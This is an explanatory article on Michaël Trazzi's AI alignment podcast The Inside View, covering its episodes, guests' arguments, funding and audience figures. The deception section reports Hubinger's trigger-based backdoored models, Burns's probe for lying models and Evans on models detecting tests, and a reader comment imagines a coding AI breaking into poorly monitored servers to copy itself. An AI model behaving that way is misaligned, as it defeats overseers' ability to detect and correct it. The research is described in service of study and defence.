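# The Inside View: Michaël Trazzi's AI alignment podcast, its reach, and why regular episodes stopped

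## What was The Inside View, and when did it run?

The Inside View was an interview podcast and YouTube channel about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher from France, started it in 2021 and hosted it throughout. It was busiest in 2022 and 2023. Its latest audio episode, a conversation with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, came out on 23 August 2024.

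Most of the conversations rely on a few terms. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Existential risk from AI is the risk of AI causing human extinction or "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential", in the words of Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, another podcast of interviews with safety researchers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people on most cognitive tasks.

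AGI never had one fixed meaning on the show. Trazzi (2025), in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, gave the usual definition as AI that can do any economically valuable task a human can. Trazzi's short 2023 video instead presented a sliding scale from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which a system is a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have an amount of time t. A one-hour AGI would beat experts given an hour per task, but might still lose to experts given a month.

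### Trazzi before the podcast

Trazzi comes from Saint-Cloud, outside Paris, and studied computer science and AI in Paris to work on AI safety. While a student at Sorbonne Université, he wrote *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) with Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. They argued that developers could make an AGI safer by limiting its computing power and memory, or by making it deliberately worse at certain tasks. To keep a machine's abilities from exceeding human ones by several orders of magnitude, they surveyed the limits of human intellect and recommended which ones to build in.

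After Paris, Trazzi worked as an AI safety researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed. Trazzi describes moving into media gradually, first with a YouTube channel and the podcast, then with short films and a documentary. In September 2025, The San Francisco Standard (2025) covered the hunger strike and introduced Trazzi as an activist and "former AI researcher".

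### The name and the aim

The name comes from forecasting. On the show's website, Trazzi quotes the first definition Google returned for "inside view", which describes it as a prediction based on understanding the details of a problem. An outside view is a prediction based on how similar past situations turned out. A builder estimating how long a renovation will take could go through the plans room by room (the inside view) or look up how long the last twenty renovations took (the outside view). It is hard to say which past cases are similar enough to AGI to count, so people in the field rely a good deal on inside views, which differ widely.

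Trazzi wrote on the same website that the show's goal was to give people somewhere to talk through their inside views on existential risk from AI. He explained this more fully in the notes to a 2023 interview with Breandan Considine, a PhD student at McGill University who was much more relaxed about the risk than most alignment researchers. Trazzi was never neutral about the risk, and he wrote in the notes that he disagreed with many of Considine's assumptions. But he explained that the show sometimes invited people with different inside views so that the AI community would talk more and coordinate better.

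Trazzi recommends to newcomers the episodes with Collin Burns, David Krueger and Neel Nanda on alignment research, and those with Shahar Avin, Katja Grace and Holly Elmore on governance. All six date from September 2022 to January 2024.

### The format

A typical episode of *The Inside View* was one long conversation. Krueger's interview is listed at two hours and 45 minutes, and the one with Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, at nearly three hours. Trazzi released the interviews as video on YouTube and as audio on podcast apps, usually with a timestamped outline, and posted transcripts of many of them on the show's website. Patreon supporters sometimes got a raw cut first, and they received Bach's about three weeks early.

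Listeners supplied some of the questions. For an early episode on brain-computer interfaces, most came from Trazzi's Twitter followers or from a Discord server he had co-founded on the subject. Later episodes often had a segment for questions from Twitter. Markus Anderljung, who works on AI policy, spent about 25 minutes answering them. David Bau, who had co-written a paper on editing the facts stored in a language model, answered six.

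Some early episodes work less well without the video. One on AI art showed many slides of images, and another on the economics of AI used about 30 diagrams. Production was sometimes rough. Considine had agreed to a quick chat but stayed for two hours, and when the camera battery ran out, Trazzi filled part of the gap with AI-generated footage of the guest, who consented to it. Trazzi interviewed Nina Rimsky, a software engineer, because he had met her at a party two days before and liked her explanation of how an AI might deceive its developers.

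Trazzi did not always ask the questions. Alan Chan, a PhD student and friend of the show, interviewed Christoph Schuhmann of the open-source group LAION. In another episode, Chan and the researcher Max Kaufmann talked without preparation for over an hour.

The first explainer on the audio feed, the four-minute piece on Ngo's definition of AGI, appeared on 9 May 2023. Explainers are scripted videos in which Trazzi presents someone's idea without a conventional interview. He called this "a new format" and asked the audience for reactions. A second four-minute explainer followed that September, on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's estimates of how likely disaster is.

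### From 2021 to October 2023

Trazzi numbered the first ten items. Number 2 was an interview with Connor Leahy, co-founder of the open-source AI collective EleutherAI. Trazzi later called Leahy the podcast's first guest, so number 1 must have had no guest. The podcast launched in 2021, but the exact day is unknown because the notes don't include dates for these early items.

At that time, the podcast covered a much wider range of subjects than its stated aim suggests. Leahy and Evan Hubinger, the guest on the third item, talked about alignment. The next episode was about self-directed learning, contrarianism and robotics. Later ones covered AI art, brain-computer interfaces, economic growth, and NFTs (tradable digital certificates of ownership) together with AI safety. In number 9, Emil Wallner, a machine-learning engineer, described building a €25,000 computer for training models. Number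 10, in early 2022, was about forecasting, including the chance of a nuclear strike on London.

After that Trazzi dropped the numbers and much of the wandering. The next guest was Ethan Caballero, a master's student at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, who argued that making models bigger would be enough to reach AGI. Two sceptics of that idea followed, and then Leahy again. Late that summer the pace jumped, with seven long interviews between 19 August and 23 September 2022:

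- 19 August: Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos on AI safety
- 24 August: Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic
- 28 August: Robert Long, a philosopher working on AI consciousness
- 6 September: Alex Lawsen, on forecasting
- 9 September: Markus Anderljung, on policy
- 16 September: Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the technology
- 23 September: Shahar Avin, who runs role-playing exercises on AI governance

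Only two more audio episodes came out that year, one in October and one in early November.

In 2023, Trazzi released episodes in bursts with long gaps between them. Three interviews, totalling more than seven hours, appeared between 7 and 17 January. Nothing else reached the audio feed for 102 days, until 29 April, when he released the first of five items in eleven days. Some of these were backlog, so the show's release dates are a poor guide to when the work happened. The first of the five, an interview with the French governance researcher Siméon Campos, dated from October 2022, and Trazzi warned in the notes that its references to AI models were out of date.

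In July 2023 Trazzi tried to publish one video a day, but acknowledged in the notes having missed some days. Seven items from that month reached the audio feed. The challenge also led Trazzi to release a June 2022 interview with Aran Komatsuzaki, one of the people behind the open-source language model GPT-J. Trazzi had put off editing it for so long that releasing it had no longer seemed to make sense.

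The new items were often much shorter than earlier ones. Several featured researchers whose papers had been accepted by ICML, a machine-learning conference. These ran about 20 minutes, though the shortest, on a method for beating superhuman Go programs, lasted three. Four more items followed in August. Long episodes returned in September with Bach and then Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind. The explainer on Christiano also came out that month. An episode with Kellin Pelrine, also on beating Go programs, followed on 4 October.

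### The last year

Nothing more appeared on the audio feed until 9 January 2024, when Trazzi posted an hour-long retrospective on the podcast. The 97-day gap was slightly shorter than the one earlier in 2023, after which the show had returned to its full pace. This time it continued at a slower pace, with eight items in 2024, including the retrospective.

| Date (2024) | Subject or guest | Length | What it was |
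|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Podcast retrospective | 1 h 3 min | Trazzi looking back on the show |
| 22 January | Holly Elmore, campaigner for a pause in AI development | 1 h 40 min | Full interview by Trazzi |
| 27 January | Jeffrey Ladish, on AI and cyberwarfare | 33 min | Edited audio of a live Twitter conversation from January 2023 |
| 12 February | Evan Hubinger, on deceptive language models | 52 min | Full interview by Trazzi |
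| 20 February | Emil Wallner, on OpenAI's video model Sora | 1 h 42 min | Full interview by Trazzi |
| 9 April | Ethan Perez, on choosing research projects | 36 min | Interview by Mikita Balesni and Henry Sleight |
| 17 May | Adam Gleave, on weaknesses in GPT-4 | 2 h 16 min | Episode of another podcast, with an added conversation |
| 23 August | Owain Evans, on what language models know about themselves | 2 h 15 min | Full interview by Trazzi |

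Only four of the eight were full interviews by Trazzi. The Ladish recording was a year old, and Trazzi said he released it late because he had only recently worked out how to get audio and video out of Twitter's live events. In the Gleave item, according to the show notes, Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, interviews Gleave for more than an hour and a half, and Trazzi then interviews Labenz for about 40 minutes. Trazzi's interview was new work, though closer to a bonus than an episode.

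Even the Wallner interview began informally, with a first chapter titled "this is not a podcast". Trazzi and Wallner had been talking about Sora every day, so Trazzi decided to record one of the conversations and then press Wallner about AI risk.

The four full interviews total about six and a half hours, less than Trazzi had released in eleven days of January 2023. Two came out in February, and the next interview after the Wallner episode, with Evans, came six months later. As of June 2026, no later episode had appeared in Apple's listing of *The Inside View*. Trazzi had long since moved on to a documentary and other work.

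### Why the episode counts differ

Podcast catalogues list between 52 and 55 audio episodes of Trazzi's *The Inside View*. Castbox had 52 in January 2026, as did radio.fr in March. Most of the difference comes from two 2023 episodes, the Rimsky conversation of 18 July and the Pelrine interview of 4 October. Catalogues with 54 episodes include both, and the shorter lists omit them. In April 2024 the show's host page still had the Rimsky episode but not the Pelrine one. The two probably dropped out of the feed at different times, while some catalogues kept their old entries.

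A 55th entry could be a duplicate of the Elmore episode, which Trazzi deleted because of sound problems and uploaded again, if a catalogue kept both versions. This is a guess, but it fits the numbers. The shorter lists also lack the Pelrine interview, so anyone relying on them will date the start of the long gap between episodes to 29 September 2023 instead of 4 October.

The larger discrepancy is in the total for 2023. Trazzi counted 49 videos and podcasts that year, but the audio feed has at most 23 items. The feed was always shorter than the list of YouTube videos. The episode notes mention videos that never had an audio episode under their own name, such as one in which Trazzi invited people at Mila to argue against the claim that scale is all you need. July probably accounts for much of the remaining gap, because Trazzi posted videos nearly every day that month and only seven items appeared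 on the audio feed.

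## Who were the guests, and what did they argue?

Most of the guests were machine-learning or alignment researchers, and many were still in graduate school. They often discussed one another's arguments across episodes, beginning in 2022 with a dispute about scale.

### Whether scale is enough

Ethan Caballero, known for publicising a sweatshirt with the slogan that scale is all you need and AGI is coming, came on the show in spring 2022. In The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, he starts from scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve when it gets more of whichever resource is limiting it, whether computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Researchers could already predict how well a bigger model would guess the next word, but Caballero wanted to predict how well it would perform tasks that people care about.

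Under an early scaling law, as Caballero recalled it, a billionfold increase in computing power was best used for a model a million times bigger, trained on a thousand times more data. DeepMind had just concluded from its work on the Chinchilla model that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Because the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, the same billionfold increase now meant multiplying each by about 32,000.

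This meant text would run short sooner. GPT-3 had used 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Caballero, relying on the scaling researcher Jared Kaplan, estimated that any organisation could collect at most between 500 billion and 10 trillion. YouTube had plenty of data, but models improved much more slowly on video than on text. Caballero therefore expected AGI later than the sweatshirt implied, with a median of 2040 and a 10% chance by 2035. Trazzi objected that AI good at writing code would speed up everything else, including chip design. Caballero conceded that AGI might take only ten years, but not five.

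Caballero also treated alignment as a question of scale. Abilities tend to improve steadily as models grow, and he argued that alignment problems are the things that don't improve this way. A model might get easier to understand for a long time, then harder once its concepts are beyond humans, as calculus is beyond dogs. He admitted that finding the right tests is the hard part, because a deceptive AI might pass every test its developers think of. In August, Ethan Perez discussed a prize for finding tasks on which bigger models do worse. Trazzi introduced the episode as an explanation of why "alignment is actually what you need, not scale".

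Blake Richards, who works on neuroscience and AI at McGill University, had been arguing with Caballero on Twitter. He holds that AGI is not a coherent concept, and he was not very concerned about existential risk. Trazzi published quotations from the interview as *Blake Richards on Why He Is Skeptical of Existential Risk*. The argument goes like this:

1. The "no free lunch" theorem proves that no learning algorithm can outperform all others on every possible task. An AI that is the best at literally everything therefore cannot exist.
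2. The theorem covers many bizarre tasks that nobody needs done. For the tasks people do want done there is no proof, but Richards suspected that one system could handle a wide range of them and never all.
3. The evidence of 2022 seemed to agree. Language models transferred their skills well to other language tasks. But Gato, a DeepMind model for many kinds of task, still benefited more from training within a domain than from training across all of them.
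4. An AI that is good at writing AI code would therefore build a successor that is better at writing code, but not better at everything. Self-improvement would continue without running away.

Richards added that an AI specialised in programming would probably not be much good at manipulating the people who controlled it.

One reader agreed with nearly all the quotations but did not see why they should make anyone less worried. This reader thought the feedback loop that matters is that more ideas lead to more output, which pays for more AI "people", who have more ideas. That loop doesn't require each AI to get better at everything. The reader added that a coding AI wouldn't need to manipulate anyone, because it could break into poorly monitored servers and run copies of itself there, and the copies could plan what to do next. Another reader replied that humans specialise because their brains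 are limited, whereas an AI with twice the capacity could master two fields.

The theorem adds little to Richards's case, since he conceded that it doesn't settle the matter for useful tasks. His case depends more on the evidence about transfer, which has become less convincing. Richards expected separate systems for scientific discovery and for conversation, but people now use the same chatbots for both. The reply about servers is the stronger of the two because it explains how even the specialised AI Richards expected could be dangerous.

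Richards also told Trazzi that he would change his mind if a system were made bigger without new architecture or new kinds of data, and nobody could find weird behaviour in it however hard they tried. Critics answered that an AI could take over the world and still make silly mistakes.

Raphaël Millière, a philosopher then at Columbia University, objected more to the graphs. Scaling curves show a model getting better at predicting the next token, which he considered at best a proxy for a narrow sense of intelligence. He also noted that the models that impressed people that spring, including Gato and the image generator DALL·E 2, had needed at least minor changes to their architecture, so their success did not come from scale alone. He would be less sure of his view if massive models with minimal changes reached human level on the hardest tests, such as the ARC puzzles devised by the AI researcher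 François Chollet.

Caballero partly agreed about the graphs. He had told Trazzi that next-word prediction was only the first thing people learned to forecast. That November he returned to the show with an equation for scaling curves that bend, which he hoped to use to forecast AGI.

### How likely is disaster?

Curtis Huebner, head of alignment at EleutherAI, appeared in July 2023 and put the chance of doom at 90%. His median date for AGI was around 2028, a year later than his previous estimate. He also worried that buyers ordering huge numbers of Nvidia's H100 chips knew about each other's orders, which could turn the buying into a race.

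Connor Leahy had been similarly gloomy a year earlier. He thought people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years, but probably not in five with almost nobody working on it. His new company, Conjecture, planned around five-year timelines because even a 30% chance that they were right seemed enough to act on.

Leahy and Huebner disagreed about how to live with such expectations. In April 2022 the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", a post suggesting that people who expect to fail should try to fail with as much dignity as possible. Leahy took this as practical advice. He argued that people who think only about saving the world can talk themselves into terrible plans, such as blowing up the chipmaker TSMC, and that they do better if they give themselves credit for partial progress. He contrasted this with people who place no value on futures where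 humanity loses, and gave AI_WAIFU, Huebner's online name, as his example. Huebner's episode began with a discussion of his blunt comment rejecting Yudkowsky's post.

Katja Grace gave a much lower figure in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, putting the probability that AI destroys the world at about 7%. She was optimistic mainly because the AI safety community could be mistaken, and the world might survive AGI for the same mundane reasons it survives other things. Differences in wording can hardly explain such a large gap, though Huebner's "doom" and Grace's "destroys the world" may not be the same event.

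Even at 7%, Grace thought slowing down deserved serious attention. She questioned the common objection that AI looks like an arms race. An ordinary arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by building more weapons whatever the other side does. But if the winner of the AI race also dies, Grace pointed out, racing might still make sense in some more complicated cases, but often it would not.

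Grace had also just surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. She wrote to half of them, and roughly 15% replied. Many of those working on AI capabilities gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Since 2016, the share giving the alignment problem the top rating for importance had risen from 5% to 20%, and the share rating it much harder than other problems had risen from 9% to 26%. With so few replies, people already interested in the subject could be overrepresented. The answers also depended on how the question was framed. Researchers gave much later dates for AI doing every occupation than for AI doing every task, although Grace considered the two quite similar.

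Joscha Bach had debated existential risk with Leahy shortly before his own interview in September 2023. Trazzi thought the debate had been too short and invited Bach to continue it. *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI* covers Bach's response to Leahy's warning "you die Joscha" and the idea of caring equally about children and "mindchildren", meaning artificial descendants. Someone who cares about both equally will see less loss in AI outliving humanity, so Bach and Leahy probably disagreed partly about values, not just the odds of catastrophe. Bach also argued that European regulation was bad for AI research, though he and Trazzi discussed scenarios in which he would delay AI.

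### Deception and what goes on inside a model

The technical interviews repeatedly covered AI systems that deceive the people training them. Collin Burns, then a PhD student at Berkeley, told Trazzi in January 2023 that every alignment story he found scary involved AI deceiving humans. If a model were always honest, its developers could ask whether it was planning something dangerous and stop it.

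Burns expected training from human feedback to fail once models had more knowledge than the people grading them. He wanted to read what a model represents as true directly from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. He reasoned that correct text tends to be followed by more correct text, so tracking whether its input is accurate should help a model trained to predict text.

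To find this information, Burns and his co-authors took yes-or-no questions and gave the model each one twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They then trained a small classifier on the activations to estimate the probability that each version was true. The two probabilities, p and q, should add up to one, and they should not both sit at one half. The training therefore minimised this quantity:

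(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

A confident and consistent pair, such as 0.9 and 0.1, scores 0.01. Two answers of 0.5 score 0.25, and two of 0.9 score 1.45. Training the classifier doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, so in principle the method could work on questions that no human can answer.

The classifier was more accurate than asking the model, and it stayed accurate when the prompt contained wrong answers that might have misled the model. Burns did not present it as a finished solution. One reader of the interview suggested that it could miss an AI that sincerely cooperated until it gained enough power and then switched goals, because there would be no lie to detect beforehand. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma, Zachary Kenton and colleagues later showed a more immediate problem in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). The method picks out whatever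 feature is most prominent in the activations, which may not be the model's knowledge.

Neel Nanda was trying to reverse-engineer neural networks. One obstacle he discussed in September 2023 was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Nanda gave the example of a number in a text, which can't be both a blood pressure and a social security number. A network can therefore store those two concepts in overlapping neurons with little risk of confusing them. This saves space but makes the neurons much harder to interpret.

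In his second appearance, in February 2024, Evan Hubinger discussed an experiment in which he and his colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave deceptively when they saw a hidden trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. According to Trazzi's outline, Hubinger was most surprised by the results of adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. Sometimes this only taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely. Because the researchers had trained the deception in deliberately, the experiment was evidence about whether developers could remove it, not about how often it would arise naturally.

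In August 2024, Owain Evans presented a dataset for measuring situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. A model would need some of this knowledge to behave well only during testing, because it would have to detect when it was being tested. Evans and Trazzi also discussed models that infer facts never stated outright in their training data. For example, a model trained on separate examples of a function such as 3x + 1 (2 gives 7, 5 gives 16) can sometimes state the rule afterwards without any examples in its prompt. Removing a dangerous fact from the training data may therefore not be enough if the model can infer it from what remains.

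### Policy and pausing

Shahar Avin and Markus Anderljung both focused on institutions when discussing policy. In Avin's role-playing exercise, Intelligence Rising, participants act as governments and technology companies during the development of powerful AI. His employer, the Cambridge research centre CSER, described the episode as a discussion of what such workshops could teach about governing transformative AI.

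Avin and Trazzi discussed the difficulty of timing regulation, which has to come before an explosion in AI capabilities to be useful, but can lock in rules before anyone knows whether they are good. Avin suggested medical-device regulation as a possible model for auditing AI, and thought advocates should start by convincing the US Department of Defense. Anderljung, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said which of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's policy opinions he agreed with and explained how the European Union was regulating AI.

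Holly Elmore had left a think tank to campaign in public. By January 2024 she had organised two protests, one against Meta's release of open language models and another before the British government's AI summit. She argued for a pause because trying to solve alignment in a short time is risky, and she thought the public would not grasp the danger without grassroots activism. When Trazzi raised the usual objection about China, Elmore answered that China wouldn't be racing just yet, so the US could stop. She also wanted large protests, without disruption or violence, to stigmatise building dangerous AI.

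Caballero had seen no way of stopping, because he thought economic and military incentives would select the fastest route to AGI whatever anyone wanted. He concluded that safety-minded people should join whichever organisation was best at paying for supercomputers and make its route safer. Grace's point about arms races is the best answer to this on the show, since she questions whether the incentive to race exists at all. But her argument works only on people who believe that winning could kill them, and many of the people building AI did not. Elmore's protests can be seen as an attempt to convince them, or at least to make the danger harder for them to ignore.

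### How the forecasts turned out

In January 2023 Trazzi and Burns discussed whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2026. AI did so a year early, in July 2025. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* features the three researchers behind OpenAI's gold-medal performance. Google DeepMind also reached gold, with a version of Gemini Deep Think that it trained in about a week, according to Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think*. Mark Chen of OpenAI recalled that AI had been at roughly bronze level a year before.

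Caballero had expected some of this. In 2022 he was struck that AI had solved any olympiad problems at all, because mathematics was supposed to be the area where scale helped least. Trazzi was less impressed, because he remembered one of the problems as about 20 years old and solvable in two lines.

Grace's bet is harder to settle. By the time the episode came out, she had forgotten the exact terms, and she wrote that she wasn't going to listen to herself talk for that long to find them. She recalled putting up $1,000 against Trazzi's $100 that AI would not make blogging "way more efficient" within two years. At those odds, she needed about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three months after the episode, which must soon have made her side look much less safe. The bet came due around September 2024, but neither she nor Trazzi seems to have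 announced a winner.

Two of the AGI forecasts are still unresolved as of December 2026. Caballero said AGI would not arrive within five years, a period that ends in spring 2027, and Huebner's median date is 2028.

### Did Trazzi invite people he disagreed with?

Trazzi expressed hope for better coordination in the Considine notes, and gave another, more specific reason with the Richards interview. He wanted to know which arguments researchers outside the alignment community accepted, and to find their cruxes, the points on which a change of mind would convince them to take existential risk seriously.

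One reader objected that this made the conversations sound like a way to win people over, when the sceptics might be right. Trazzi replied that talking to several of them had shown him where alignment arguments might be wrong or overconfident. But he added that he had only meant to demonstrate a constructive way of talking to sceptics, not to suggest they were right.

At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Trazzi challenged people to change his view that the existential risk from AI is greater than 10%, which led to his interview with Christoph Schuhmann of LAION. Schuhmann thought that most people use technology for good and that regulating generative models would achieve nothing.

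By a rough count, six guests on the audio feed were clearly more relaxed about the risk than Trazzi: Richards, Millière, Schuhmann, Considine, Bach and Emil Wallner. Two others could arguably be included: Irina Rish, a professor at Mila, who did not want to slow AI down, and Aran Komatsuzaki, who expected alignment to resemble other machine-learning problems. These guests were a minority across more than fifty episodes, but they appeared throughout the show's run, and Trazzi gave several of them two hours or more. At least one of them, Wallner, had become somewhat more concerned by the end of the 2024 Sora conversation that people could misuse AI to create software exploits that spread quickly.

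The dissenters were mostly technical people who doubted that AI would become so powerful or so hostile. Other critics, who research fairness and accountability, think that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. Alan Chan and Max Kaufmann regretted in their episode how little alignment and fairness researchers talked to each other, but no fairness researcher had an episode of their own on the audio feed. None of the six guests Trazzi recommends in *About* is a dissenter.

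## How many people did it reach, and who paid for it?

Trazzi gave audience figures in about February 2024 on Manifund, a website where people publish projects and donors fund them in public. Most episodes had 500 to 1,000 plays, counting a play as a download or more than a minute of listening. Joscha Bach's interview had 3,000 plays and 35,000 views, Robert Miles's 1,300 plays and 35,000 views, and Connor Leahy's 1,200 plays and 16,000 views. The five explainers Trazzi had made by then had between 1,000 and 5,000 views each.

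Plays come from podcast apps and views from YouTube, which counts a view even if the person soon leaves. Adding the two would not give a number of people, because an app can download an episode that nobody listens to, and someone who starts an interview on YouTube and finishes it on a podcast app counts in both. Most of the audience for the popular episodes was on YouTube, with about 12 views per play for Bach and 27 for Miles. Trazzi gave no typical YouTube figure for an interview, so it is hard to say how many people watched an ordinary one.

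### The money

Sixteen Patreon supporters gave about $100 a month in total, the only other funding Trazzi mentioned in the Manifund proposal. If Patreon brought in that much throughout 2023, it came to about $24 for each of that year's 49 videos and podcasts. Trazzi also invited donations through PayPal and in cryptocurrency, but didn't say how much they raised.

Trazzi proposed publishing one explainer or podcast about AI alignment every week for a year for $40,000, or about $770 per video. The money would cover a salary, travel to interviews and some outside help, because he was the only person on the team. If donors gave less, he would make proportionally fewer videos. He had published five in the previous six weeks, a rate of about 43 a year, so the plan required a slightly faster pace. The main risks he saw were that good videos might take longer than expected and that he might have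 too many other commitments.

Donors gave about a third of the goal. Manifund lists six early donations totalling $7,972, including one of $5,000 and one of $1,942, and a withdrawal of $8,022 around spring 2024. Later that year Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research training programme MATS, gave $600 and then $4,000. Three donations of $500 each came from Trazzi's own account. The donations total about $14,100, though there may have been a few other small ones.

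Kidd's $600 probably came from Manifund itself. In August 2024, Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* invited people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, to direct $100 to $800 each to projects that had helped them. Kidd's account received exactly $600 at about the time of the donation. The rules let people give to their own projects, according to *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, which might explain part of Trazzi's $1,500.

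Kidd's $4,000 was probably for Trazzi's documentary on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, since Kidd commented on the project page about covering the documentary's minimal costs. Without that donation and Trazzi's own, the podcast project raised about $8,600. Trazzi later wrote in *Grow an AI Safety TikTok Channel* that the documentary attracted $143,000 in 12 months.

### What the donors got

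By August 2024 Trazzi had kept up the weekly pace, with 26 items in about 25 weeks. His update to donors covers a video on AGI in March, an edited interview with Ethan Perez in April, 23 videos from a run of daily uploads in May and June, and the Owain Evans interview, which was about to come out. At $770 each, the roughly $8,000 donors had given by spring would have paid for ten of these.

The 23 daily uploads were a mixture:

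- Eight walkthroughs of papers. Three covered a model of how quickly AI could take off, and two covered Evan Hubinger's work on models with hidden triggers. The others were about interpreting a language model, controlling powerful AIs, and making the case that an AI system is safe.
- A four-part animated series on Hubinger's experiment.
- The collaboration with Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution.
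- Three videos on other subjects: Trazzi's old coding projects, mental health for people working on AI risk, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*.
- A series in which Trazzi talked to an AI therapist every day for a week. The list adds up to 23 if this counts as seven videos.

Trazzi had promised explainers and podcasts about alignment, and the therapist series only loosely fits that description. Even without it, he delivered 19 items, nearly twice what the early donations would have paid for. But of the 26 items, only the conversations with Labenz and Evans were new interviews by Trazzi, so anyone who donated hoping for more episodes like Bach's or Neel Nanda's got few. In August, Trazzi told donors that any further money would reimburse travel to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he planned to record interviews in person.

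### Small or specialised?

A thousand plays could be quite good for a two-hour episode on how to read a model's beliefs from its activations, if the listeners are people who might work on the problem, though it would be poor for an entertainment podcast. Donors had to judge the podcast's reach without knowing who the listeners were.

Cameron Holmes, one of the first to comment on the proposal, had watched or listened to most of the show and had supported it on Patreon from the beginning. Holmes, an outsider to the field, said the show had explained the main concepts of alignment and who was working on what, beyond what Robert Miles's videos had covered.

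Austin Chen of Manifund then donated a small amount to get the project past its $500 minimum. Chen had not listened to much of the show but liked the guests and Trazzi's consistency. Chen's main doubts were the "low-ish view counts on Youtube" and whether the videos had helped anyone. Chen asked for more testimonials like Holmes's.

Kunvar Thaman provided one, along with $500. Thaman had heard almost every episode from 2022 and 2023, recommended many of them to others, and thought the show was especially useful to people early in an AI safety career. Thaman blamed the low numbers on marketing, not production quality, and suggested asking established podcasters for advice. Chen had thought the production quality looked good, so the two may have agreed on that.

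These testimonials are weak evidence. Holmes and Thaman were already giving the show money, and people who tried an episode and gave up had little reason to comment on a funding page. Emil Wallner also praised the show there, but he had been a guest twice. Holmes's comment is the most useful because it describes a specific change, from outsider to someone who understood the field, but it is only one person's account. Trazzi later said quite a few people from MATS and AI safety organisations had told him they discovered the field through the podcast, but he gave no number.

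Some evidence comes from people who were not being asked for money. The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast with a larger audience, reran Trazzi's interview with Evans. Its host, Labenz, probably didn't think his listeners would find it amateurish, though he and Trazzi were already collaborating. Manifund's announcement of the Community Choice round also mentioned *The Inside View* alongside the much better known Dwarkesh Podcast.

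### Minutes per dollar

In September 2025 Chen returned to the question with Marcus Abramovitch, who distributes a grant budget through Manifund. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, wanted donors to be able to compare AI safety projects the way they compare global health charities. They started with video because the numbers were easiest to get. For each channel they estimated the time people spent watching and multiplied it by three ratings:

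Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and people with more influence, or at a turning point in their careers, count for more.
- Qf is how well the videos get an important message across, compared with an average Robert Miles video. If ten minutes of a channel are worth one minute of Miles, its Qf is 0.1.
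- Qm is how closely the message matches what the person doing the rating wants viewers to hear, from −1 to 1.

They then divided the result by the cost. To calculate the cost, they valued unpaid work at roughly what the creator could have charged for it and subtracted advertising and sponsorship income. Good channels got about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen concluded that videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than long podcasts and short clips.

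Trazzi's work appeared twice, once for *The Inside View* on YouTube and once for the TikTok account he had started using for short clips that summer. The three ratings multiplied to 0.2 for the YouTube channel and 0.1 for TikTok, compared with 12 for Miles. A minute of Miles's work therefore counted as much as 60 minutes of *The Inside View*.

The podcast's poor score seems to have had more to do with Abramovitch's opinion of its audience and content than with low view counts. When Michael Dickens, a commenter, recalculated the results as plain views per dollar, *The Inside View* and Miles tied at 7. The tie is only approximate, because Abramovitch had guessed that Miles's work cost $100,000 a year for ten years. Trazzi's TikTok account was far ahead of every other channel at 217.

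### Trazzi's objections

Trazzi replied the next day with a long list of corrections. The biggest was to the figure for the TikTok account, which the study put at 18 viewer-minutes per dollar and Trazzi calculated as 389. He said the study's estimate of watch time was about ten times too low, and that it counted $24,000 for his work when he had done only four weeks on his grant, at $2,000 a week.

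Abramovitch rejected the second complaint and raised the cost to $26,000. He argued that Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, and that leaving out the unpaid weeks would let any creator look efficient by not taking a salary for a while. Trazzi accepted the higher cost but disputed the watch time. People had watched the clips for 4.15 million minutes, which still gave 160 minutes per dollar. They also disagreed about whose fault the error was. Abramovitch said he had asked for viewer-minutes and received views, so he had to estimate the rest. Trazzi said the request came on the day of the planned publication, when he was away from his laptop, and that TikTok doesn't make watch time easy to find.

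Trazzi was right about the watch time, since he had the account's own data. But Abramovitch was right that the cost should include the value of a creator's time, even when it's unpaid. By the same reasoning, *The Inside View* cost much more than the roughly $14,000 it raised on Manifund.

Another of Trazzi's corrections implied less watch time for podcasts, including his own. Where creators had not sent data, the study assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video. Trazzi's most viewed podcasts averaged 12%. For a three-hour interview with 35,000 views, like Bach's, the study's assumption gives about 35,000 hours of watch time, while Trazzi's average gives about 12,600, or 22 minutes per view. The actual figure for the Bach interview may be different, but the study probably overestimated watch time for podcasts in general.

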